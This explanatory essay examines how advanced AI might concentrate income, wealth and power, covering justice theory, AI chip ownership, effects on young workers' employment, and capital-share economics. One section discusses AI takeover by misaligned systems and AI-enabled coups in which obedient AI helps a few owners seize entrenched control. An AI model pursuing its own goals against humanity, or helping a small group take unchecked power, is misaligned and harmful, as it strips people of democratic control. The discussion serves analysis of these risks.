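# How advanced AI could shift power and resources among people, and what theories of justice say about it

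## What do power, resources and justice mean here?

Advanced AI here means AI that can do most or all of the work people now do, including research, administration and security work. No system can do all of that yet. If one is built, it could change who earns an income, who owns the things that produce income, and who can make other people obey. Economists have mostly studied what automation does to wages and ownership, while a smaller group of AI researchers has looked at what it could do to governments. Philosophers have developed theories of justice, most of them older than the technology, that can be used to judge the resulting arrangements.

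Imagine a country of fifty million people in which AI systems do nearly all the work. They run the farms and warehouses, design the products, assess the taxes and guard the border. Four firms own the systems and the data centres that run them. The systems do exactly what the firms tell them. The country produces far more than it used to, and almost nobody has a job.

One question about this country is who gets what, and in particular how much of the output reaches the people who own no part of the four firms. A separate question is who can command whom, which depends on who decides what the systems do and whether anybody else can refuse or overrule that decision. People can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the owners pay everyone else a generous allowance. Nobody is poor, but the owners could stop the payments tomorrow, and the police and the ministries run on their machines.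 Or suppose parliament and the courts keep firm control of the systems, but the voters choose a tax regime that leaves a tenth of the population in hardship. Those people are poor, but ordinary politics can still help them. The first case appears in *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which suggests that AI might create so much wealth that most people live far better than the very richest do today, provided that the people in power choose to allow it.

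### Resources, power, and how one becomes the other

Resources include income, which is what a person or firm receives over a period, and wealth, which is what they own at a given moment. AI adds two more, computing power and access to AI systems. Computing power (the chips, the data centres and the electricity to run them) determines the size of an AI workforce, since an owner with more chips can run more copies of a system. Access is a separate resource because companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, as 80,000 Hours observes, so a person with money may still be unable to buy the best.

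Power is the ability to get the outcomes one prefers, even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They distinguish military power (control over force), political power (control over law), economic power (control over what an economy produces) and epistemic power (control over the information from which people form their beliefs). Because power in this sense is an ability, a firm that could cut off a city's electricity has power over that city even if it never does so.

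People can use each of these things to gain the others. Wealth becomes political power when its owner pays for lobbying and election campaigns, or when a government comes to depend on a few firms for its revenue. 80,000 Hours argues that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies supplied nearly all the revenue, much of that reason would disappear. People with political power can gain wealth by awarding themselves contracts and property rights. Control over information helps with both, because people who don't know what is happening cannot organise against it.

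Rich people have always bought influence and rulers have always enriched themselves, but their need for other people's cooperation has limited both. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even a dictator depends on soldiers to supply force and civil servants to carry out decisions. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million today. Anyone with enough money could hire that many people, but those workers could strike, leak information, resign or work slowly. An owner who can buy obedient AI labour no longer has to persuade people to do the work.

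Power concentration means that a small number of people gain unchecked control over everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes unchecked power as power without accountability or democratic control, so a monopolist whom a court can fine or break up does not have it. The world is far from this kind of concentration. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, equal to 0.6% of world output of about $110 trillion. Even this figure overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of everything it buys from suppliers.

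Stead and Hobbs break the extreme case into three parts: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. These parts help sort scenarios. For example, a developer that gains a commanding lead and then loses it to rivals has only acquired power. The second part is open to dispute. Stead and Hobbs hold that concentrated power does harm only when someone uses it, but many philosophers would reply that living at someone's mercy is already a wrong, however kindly that person behaves.

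### How close advanced AI may be

The leading AI companies are openly trying to build systems that are better and cheaper than people at most or all tasks, and according to 80,000 Hours, several of their chief executives expect to succeed within a few years. These executives know their systems well, but they also use such predictions to raise money.

Researchers who aren't company executives have given later and not very consistent dates. In a survey of people who had published in leading AI journals, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations only by 2116. Because an occupation is a set of tasks, it is hard to see how the respondents' beliefs about technology could explain a gap of nearly seventy years, and part of it probably comes from the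 wording of the questions. The survey is also some years old, and AI systems have improved a lot since.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Some researchers think it could follow soon after advanced AI, because AI systems able to do AI research would speed up the building of their successors. The median respondent in the same survey gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence.

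Forecasts thus range from a few years to the next century, and nobody has a method that would settle the matter. The subject is still worth studying because systems that fall well short of the full definition could automate a large fraction of human work. Some of the work that matters most for power may also be automated early. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, put a 30% chance on a G20 country fielding, by 2030, a lethal weapon that acts with no human in the loop.

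### Why obedient AI does not settle these questions

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which means that an AI system reliably does what those who direct it intend. A badly misaligned system might pursue its own goals. The worst outcome of that kind is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against the will of all people. Solving alignment would remove most or all of that danger.

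Solving alignment would not change the imagined country, because its AI systems are already perfectly aligned with four firms. The systems will help the owners do whatever they intend, whether that is sharing the proceeds or dissolving parliament. In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, one reader remarked ironically that if somebody told AI systems to take over a country, and the systems did so and then handed the power back to that person, alignment would seem to be working.

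Better alignment could make power concentration more likely by removing a would-be dictator's fear that his AI systems might turn on him. That fear gives him a reason to keep human soldiers and officials, and 80,000 Hours lists it among the things that could hold power-seekers back.

Some people use "alignment" more broadly, for AI that respects human values in general or refuses unlawful orders. Such AI would block some abuses, which is why several researchers want developers to train AI to follow the law. But somebody still has to decide whose values count, or who writes the law that the AI follows, so the question of who commands whom remains open.

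### Distributive and relational justice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes its core definition from the *Institutes* of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, which defines justice as the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due. The entry calls this the most plausible candidate for a core definition. One consequence it draws is that people can demand what is due to them as a matter of justice, whereas they can only ask for charity. If the citizens of the imagined country have a claim of justice to part of the output, then the owners of the four firms are settling a debt when they pay the allowance, and an owner who stops paying wrongs them. If the citizens have no such claim, the allowance is a gift that they can't demand.

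Distributive justice concerns what shares of income, wealth, opportunity or other goods people are due. Any theory of it has to specify what is shared, among whom, and by what rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* lists these as the dimensions along which such theories vary. In the imagined country, what is shared might be money, stock in the four firms, or time on their computers. The recipients might be the citizens, everyone whose writing helped train the systems, or all of humanity. The rule might be equal shares, shares according to need or to what people deserve, or whatever results from free exchange. Two people who agree on the rule can still disagree about the outcome if one is thinking of income within one country and the other of wealth across the world.

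Advanced AI makes the second question harder in a way that older writers had little reason to consider. *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a draft survey of the field that has not yet been peer reviewed, discusses basic assumptions that theorists may have to rethink. One candidate comes from John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped the modern debate. For Rawls and those he influenced, distributive principles apply among people who take part in a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. If AI does all the work, most citizens contribute nothing to production, and on a strict reading they might fall outside the venture. The standard objection to limiting justice to participants is that it would also exclude seriously disabled people and future generations. That objection was strong before AI, and it becomes stronger if nearly everyone is at risk of exclusion.

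Relational justice is the view that justice requires people to stand to one another as equals, whatever their shares. Elizabeth Anderson, whose 1999 article "What is the Point of Equality?" did much to launch the modern version, objected that philosophers had become absorbed in measuring out fair portions and had lost sight of oppression and social rank. Iris Marion Young had argued earlier that power does not fit the language of portions at all. A person can own a house alone on an island, but nobody can have power alone there, since power is a relation between people that institutions create and sustain. On this view the first thing to ask about the four firms is whether their owners answer to anyone. (Philosophers also call a theory "relational" when it limits duties of justice to people who share a state or some other association. That is a separate claim about who is included.)

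The two approaches overlap. Large gaps in wealth allow some people to dominate others, and those who dominate tend to become wealthier, so relational theorists have reasons to care about shares. Some distributive theorists have responded by adding social standing to the list of goods that a just society distributes. Others think that fair shares and equal standing are independent values, and that a perfectly fair distribution can still produce a society of superiors and inferiors. The choice between these positions matters most in the case of the generous owners, because the shares there may be fair.

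David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that nobody would ever have thought of justice in a world where everyone already had whatever they could want. AI might bring something close to that abundance in food, medicine or entertainment, but it cannot do so for everything. For example, a country's army can follow only one final command, so if one person or group has the power to give it, others cannot.

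### When an inequality is an injustice

An inequality is a difference in what people have or can do, and statisticians can measure it without making a moral judgement. An injustice is a wrong in which someone does not receive what they are due. Neither implies the other. A thief who steals a computer from a rich woman commits an injustice even though the theft makes their holdings more equal, and the woman can demand the computer back even if she was richer than she deserved to be.

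An inequality is unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gifted person's early death from cancer can be called an injustice only metaphorically, because nobody brought it about. An agent can be responsible without intending the result. An official who forgets to deliver aid to a person in need commits an injustice through negligence, and a state that fails to prevent a deprivation it could have prevented may be similarly responsible.

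This requirement gives the four firms a defence. They built good systems, customers bought them freely, rival firms and human workers lost business, and nobody cheated. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, would have gone further. He held that justice applies to how individuals behave, and that calling a society's overall distribution just or unjust makes as little sense as speaking of a "moral stone".

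Young answered that many people, each pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, can together produce what she called structural injustice. David Estlund has objected that calling something an injustice expresses a grievance, which makes sense only against an agent who is to blame. The dispute is unresolved, and it matters for AI because much of the change may come through thousands of ordinary business decisions. Still, it may matter less here than in the cases Young had in mind. Legislatures can change the rules of property, contract and tax that markets depend on, and people are discussing AI's effects on ownership before most of them have happened. If a government foresees an outcome, can prevent it and lets it happen, it is fairly easy to identify the government as an agent to blame.

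Whether that agent has done wrong depends on the answers to the three distributive questions and on what equal standing requires. Economics cannot supply those answers. A forecast that automation will move income from workers to owners is a claim about causes. Concluding from it that the government should tax the owners requires a moral premise, and so does concluding that the government should wait until everyone agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that existing laws shape people's prospects at every moment, so leaving them alone amounts to judging that the present arrangement is better than any available alternative.

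## Who owns advanced AI today, and who has gained from it?

In the imagined country, four firms owned every AI system and every data centre. The closest real comparison is the ownership of the chips that train and run today's models. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, or multiples of what one Nvidia H100 chip can do. Google is the largest owner, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts its share at around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

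### Chips, companies and countries

Most of these chips are in the United States. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of AI computing power since 2022 there, about 10% in China and the remaining 18% or so elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than the single cluster in Indiana that Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic share.

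Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share that Chinese companies own at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power in the country, though the true number could be less than half that or more than double. Domestic production does not close the gap with the United States, since Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

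Even fewer companies make the chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anyone who could stop TSMC's deliveries would have power over all the large owners.

The company that owns a chip also doesn't always decide how it is used. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all of their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so the 71% includes many of the chips on which OpenAI and Anthropic train their models. A cloud company has some power over these developers because it could decline to renew their contracts, but a developer whose model is in high demand can bargain too. Most of the world's AI chips serve other purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use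 most AI compute* puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, out of a world total of about 20 million. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose which posts and adverts people see.

Very few organisations could afford to join this group. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. AI revenue is also uneven. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn combined.

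The profits of the five big chip owners also reach pension funds and small savers, who hold some of the companies' publicly traded shares. Those savers have little say in what the companies do, and at Google's parent company and Meta the founders hold shares with extra votes. OpenAI and Anthropic funded their early growth privately. While those two companies were small, ordinary savers could get a stake only indirectly, for example through shares in Microsoft or Amazon, and most of the increase in value went to founders, employees and the investors the companies accepted.

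### Who can use the models

Access to AI is much more widespread than ownership. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of ability. The average gap is 8 points, which *The Epoch Brief* compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

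A four-month lag limits how long any company can charge a high price for a given level of ability, since customers can soon get something similar without paying for a licence. It does much less to equalise power, because a person who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. The lag applies only to models whose test results are public, and outsiders are further behind the models that companies keep private.

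Use of AI by American workers and firms has grown quickly from a low base. In the first edition of the Census Bureau's survey, in September 2023, only 3.7% of firms said they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. Surveys from 2024 and 2025 put use among workers at nearly 50%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes workers who occasionally ask a chatbot for help, even if their employers have no plans for AI. Economists at the New York Fed (2026) found that firms using AI seldom reported layoffs and adjusted their workforces mainly by retraining workers.

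### Young workers in exposed jobs

Total employment so far doesn't show the effect one would expect if AI were already moving large amounts of income away from workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. The effects it does report are narrow. On one online platform for freelancers, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while other research found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. These are old results about a weak model, but they show that AI can benefit some people in a market while harming others.

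The most detailed evidence on who is losing comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, using ratings made with GPT-4, a model from 2023.

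Across the whole sample, employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. The picture changes for workers aged 22 to 25. In the two most exposed groups their employment fell by about 11%, while in the three least exposed groups it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young people who worked in exposed occupations in November 2022, there would now be 110 if their numbers had kept pace. There are about 89, which is 19% fewer. By the same measure the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. (The 13% decline that many articles still quote comes from the first version of the study, which used a different method.)

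Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have been hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, rather than dismissing them at a higher rate. Base pay has hardly changed. The losses also depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations in which users mostly hand tasks over to the model from those in which they mostly work on tasks with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group. Employment was flat or rising in the second, especially among older workers.

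One proposed explanation is that language models are better at reproducing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge to offer employers, while someone with twenty years in the job has a lot of both.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their regressions also give a reason for caution. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

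| Other differences allowed for | Relative change, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for education halves the estimate. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as a general surplus of them. The adjustment may also remove part of AI's true effect, because AI is good at the things colleges teach. The regressions cannot distinguish these explanations. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same economists add that the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and that exposed and unexposed occupations sometimes diverged before generative AI spread.

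### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists have been blaming AI for the effects of remote work, which spread through the same offices shortly before AI did. An occupation's exposure to AI and its suitability for working from home have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom. Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring, since beginners need supervision and learn partly by sitting near colleagues.

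Lambert and Schindler assembled records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they tested AI exposure alone, it predicted that the junior share of new hires would fall about 5 percentage points more in occupations with high exposure than in those with low exposure. Remote work alone predicted a fall of about the same size. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and they often could not distinguish it from zero. In their example, about one in twenty new hires for financial analyst jobs had switched from a junior to a senior person by 2025, relative to construction carpentry.

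At the New York Fed, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, reached a similar conclusion from unemployment figures. The rate among American graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while the rate among older graduates fell slightly. They estimate that remote work can explain 64% of the rise up to 2024. They also found that one large company hired fewer inexperienced people when the pandemic closed its offices and returned to hiring them after it reopened, except on teams whose members worked in different places. This is good evidence of a mechanism, although it comes from software engineers at a single firm. Data on pay also support this explanation. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask, an economist there, found that new workers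 in jobs suited to remote work earn less than others, with no consistent penalty in jobs exposed to AI.

The payroll study and *The Broken Ladder* seem to conflict, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure and the gap they found barely changed. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues were explaining how many young people hold jobs in American firms, up to the middle of 2026, while Lambert and Schindler were explaining the junior share of new hires in four countries, up to 2025. Because AI exposure and remote work overlap so heavily, modest differences in data can also change which one appears responsible. Lambert and Schindler checked for this with simulations and concluded that only an implausibly bad measure of AI exposure would produce their result by mistake.

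Timing gives a little evidence about how much AI and remote work each contributed. David Deming, a Harvard economist, told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out, and AI cannot have caused that. Few firms used AI in 2023, so it is also a poor explanation for the first year of the decline. But remote work jumped in 2020 and has stayed high since, so it does not obviously explain why the gap in exposed occupations kept growing between July 2025 and June 2026. Plausibly, remote work caused much of the early decline and AI has added to it more recently, but no study has yet shown this.

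In the newest test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. They chose that summer because it might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% from June to August (Reporter.gr, *Is artificial intelligence "killing" jobs for university graduates?*), within the 6.3% to 7.8% range of earlier summer averages since 2022 (TechRadar, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*). The rate did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees, and including people who want a job but have stopped looking did not change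 this result. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of a link with remote work.

This result is compatible with the payroll figures. Young people's employment across the whole ADP sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss in more exposed ones. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works at a hospital reception desk isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but she isn't unemployed either. She may later earn less or advance more slowly, which unemployment statistics would not show.

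It is also unclear which young people are affected. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees, and infers that AI is probably not responsible, since those without degrees are less likely to work in exposed occupations. But *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which also draws on the household survey, found that within exposed occupations the fall in employment was among young workers without a degree. If that is right, rising unemployment in both groups is weaker evidence against AI as the cause than the institute supposes. On the same paper's estimates, established employees are among those who have gained. Real hourly earnings in exposed occupations rose by about 3% among graduates and among workers aged 30 to 49, with no detectable change for those under 30.

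### Does AI narrow the gaps between workers?

Field experiments are more encouraging about beginners. *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, studied customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations with customers. Productivity rose on average, and novices and less skilled agents gained much more than experienced ones. This is probably because the assistant passed on the practices of the strongest workers, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026). It gave beginners good answers that veterans had worked out years before, so veterans learned little from it.

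A trial in Kenya had the opposite result. Otis and colleagues randomly gave some small-business owners an AI mentor built on GPT-4, which they could consult through a messaging app, and gave the others an ordinary business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to business results. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, but those whose businesses had been doing badly did worse than similar owners without it.

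The tasks may account for the difference. A support agent handles problems that colleagues have solved many times, and the right answer is usually in the records. An owner whose shop is failing has to choose which question to ask, judge whether the advice suits the shop, and find the money to follow it. People who already run a business well are better able to do all of that. So AI probably narrows gaps where the work has known good answers and widens them where the benefit depends on the user's judgement. This is a guess from two experiments, both using models that are now several generations old. A stronger model might give struggling owners better advice, or successful owners might find even more profitable uses for it.

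Neither experiment could show what happens to people whom firms never hire. In ADP data analyzed by SIEPR, Stanford's Institute for Economic Policy Research, customer service is one of the occupations in which employment has fallen for young workers but held up or grown for older ones. The assistant that helps novices most may also let a manager run the department with fewer of them. If so, pay and performance could become more equal among a firm's workers while the firm hires fewer people. Firms could instead keep their teams and take on more work. Their choice will depend partly on how much more their customers want to buy.

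### From partial to full automation

Nearly all of economists' measurements of AI's effects on workers so far compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. This works because the less exposed occupations still need people. They have also absorbed most of the young workers whom the exposed ones stopped hiring, which is a large part of why total employment has held up. Advanced AI would leave few or no such occupations to absorb workers or serve as a comparison group.

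The gains of experienced workers are just as hard to project forward. A senior accountant benefits when AI drafts reports, because a person still has to judge them and deal with clients, and she can now handle more clients. Once AI can do those tasks too, it competes with her. So even if a study correctly finds that AI raised her pay in 2026, nobody can infer from it how AI will affect her pay later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in earlier waves of technology, people stayed employed and real wages kept rising because humans could do such a wide range of tasks. Advanced AI, by definition, would be able to do most or all of that range too.

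Ownership is different because its present distribution could persist as AI advances. Five companies own most AI chips, but this has little effect on most people's incomes today because they live mainly on wages. If machines did the work instead, ownership would matter a great deal to people's incomes, and those companies would start with a large lead. How much income would move from workers to owners depends on how easily machines can replace people throughout the economy, and we can learn very little about that from 2026 employment figures.

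## Would automation move income from workers to owners?

Economists divide a country's income into wages and the income of people who own capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and anything else productive that isn't labour. They call the owners' fraction the capital share. Historically, this share mostly hasn't risen when owners saved their income and bought more capital, because capital has needed workers.

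Suppose a delivery company has ten drivers and ten vans. An eleventh van is useful as a spare, but a fifteenth adds almost nothing because nobody is free to drive it. If every delivery company in the city buys more vans, drivers become scarce relative to vans, so the companies compete for drivers and wages rise. Each van earns less, and may earn so much less that the owners' total income falls even though they have more vans.

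Now suppose the vans drive themselves. A fifteenth van delivers about as many parcels as the tenth, and the company doesn't need another driver for it. Owners can go on adding vans and keep nearly all the proceeds. They would still face other limits, such as the number of parcels people want to send, and economists disagree about how tight such limits would be across a whole economy.

Capital and labour are gross complements if accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, as with the ordinary vans, and gross substitutes if it raises that share.

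### A worked example

Economists often describe this with the CES production function (the initials stand for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. r determines how easily capital and labour can replace each other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of renting machines, firms use about 2% more machines per worker.

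If firms compete, and pay for each input what one more unit of it would add to output, then

capital share = aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

and the wage is (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1 − r). When s is below 1, r is negative, so K^r shrinks as capital grows and the capital share falls. When s is above 1, r is positive and the share rises.

Let a be 0.35 and keep labour fixed at 1. The table shows what happens when capital grows from 1 to 10.

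| Case | Output | Capital share | Wage | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, K = 1 | 1.00 | 35% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| K = 10, s = 0.5 | 1.46 | 5% | 1.39 (+113%) | 0.07 |
| K = 10, s = 1 | 2.24 | 35% | 1.46 (+124%) | 0.78 |
| K = 10, s = 2 | 3.09 | 63% | 1.14 (+76%) | 1.94 |
| K = 10, perfect substitutes | 4.15 | 84% | 0.65 (no change) | 3.50 |

When s is 0.5, the owners' income falls to about a fifth of its former level, even though they have ten times as much capital. When s is 2, their income rises more than fivefold, and workers receive a much smaller share of a much larger output. But wages rise in both cases, so a falling labour share doesn't imply a falling wage.

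If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, adding machines doesn't raise wages, because they increase output without making workers more productive. Cheaper machines can lower wages. If a machine can do a worker's whole job, no employer will pay the worker more than the machine costs to run. When better engineering cuts that cost from $30 an hour to $5, pay for the job has to fall too.

Wages can also fall if AI is a good but imperfect substitute for people. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models people and AI carrying out tasks together, using ordinary equipment. More AI makes each worker more useful, but it also spreads the equipment over more tasks if the amount of equipment stays the same. Labour's share of income falls once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour (a measure of how easily one can replace the other) exceeds 1, but the wage falls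 only once it exceeds about 3.

### Piketty and the self-replicating factory

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated, because rich people save more and earn higher returns, until something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argue in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

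Piketty's account requires capital and labour to be gross substitutes. Trammell and Patel think the historical evidence is against this. The capital share in rich countries has fluctuated between 20% and 40% while their capital has grown enormously, which would be an odd coincidence if capital did not depend on labour. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

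Inventors' behaviour is further evidence that machines have not been close substitutes for workers. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that did the same job, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better. Inventors would then concentrate on getting more out of machines, but they have mostly tried to save labour.

Piketty's main evidence against capital and labour being complements came from Britain and France. In the mid-twentieth century, both countries had less capital relative to output than they had earlier or have now. If capital and labour were complements, the capital share should have risen, but it fell. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who argued that the pattern reverses when one excludes housing and accounts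 properly for depreciation and prices.

All of this evidence comes from economies in which every machine needed people somewhere in its supply chain. Once robots and AI can mine the metal, build the factories and run them, Trammell and Patel expect the supply of workers to stop limiting the growth of capital. Capital's share of income would then rise towards 100%, and most people's incomes would depend on what they own.

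Wealth is distributed much more unequally than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth (corrected from 0.83 in January 2026). If wages became negligible and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini they found for any country was 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

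They expect it to go higher, because people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Company shares should gain more from automation, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is well over 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. All these forecasts are for income before taxes and transfers, so a government that taxed the owners and paid everyone else could still make disposable incomes fairly equal.

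The gaps could also keep growing. Suppose two people each own $1 million, and the first reinvests 90% of her returns while the second reinvests 50%. If capital earns 5% a year, the first is not quite twice as rich as the second after thirty years. If it earns 20%, she is about eight times as rich. Today, when the rich accumulate capital, returns fall and wages rise, which limits this divergence. If machines replaced labour, accumulating capital would no longer have that effect.

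Rich people may also continue to earn higher returns than other investors. Some of the fastest growth happens in young private companies that are mostly closed to ordinary savers, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in their early years. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of proprietary technology, which small investors have no good way to value. AI could help small investors assess such companies or pool their savings. Trammell and Patel leave open whether the gap in returns would widen or narrow, but they expect full automation to slow poor countries' catch-up growth and to make inheritance matter more.

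Inequality would therefore keep rising forever only if capital and labor were gross substitutes, some people saved more or earned higher returns than others for generations, and governments did not reverse the rise.

### How far would the capital share rise?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100%. People invest only if the return covers the machine's loss of value and compensates them for waiting. Albrecht supposes they want about 3% a year for waiting. Fast progress makes older machines obsolete, so AI hardware might lose 30% of its value annually, and an investment would have to earn 33% a year to be worthwhile. If accumulation pushed the return below that, people would stop adding capital, and capital's share would settle at perhaps 60%, 70% or 80%.

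In the worked example, the capital share depends heavily on this hurdle. If a unit of capital costs one unit of output and s is 2, an extra unit of capital adds 0.35 units of output a year at the start, 0.19 when K has reached 10, and never less than about 0.12, however large K gets. Investors who need to earn 8% therefore never stop adding capital, and the capital share approaches 100%. If they need 20%, they stop when K is about 8.6 and the capital share is 61%. Faster technological progress would raise the hurdle, but it would also raise returns by making each new machine more productive. Albrecht doesn't claim to know which effect would be stronger.

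He is less convincing when he argues that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. In the example, the wage stays at 0.65 even when they are. If a robot can do a job 1% more cheaply than a person, the person can keep the job by accepting 1% less pay. The wage approaches zero only if the machines become nearly free.

Albrecht also disputes who would bear the global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will accumulate less capital until its scarcity raises the pre-tax return enough to offset the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. In the example with s = 2, halving capital from 10 to 5 lowers the wage by about 18%. But if capital and labor were perfect substitutes, halving capital wouldn't change the wage. His argument is therefore strong for a transition in which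 people still work alongside machines, but weak for the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel have in mind.

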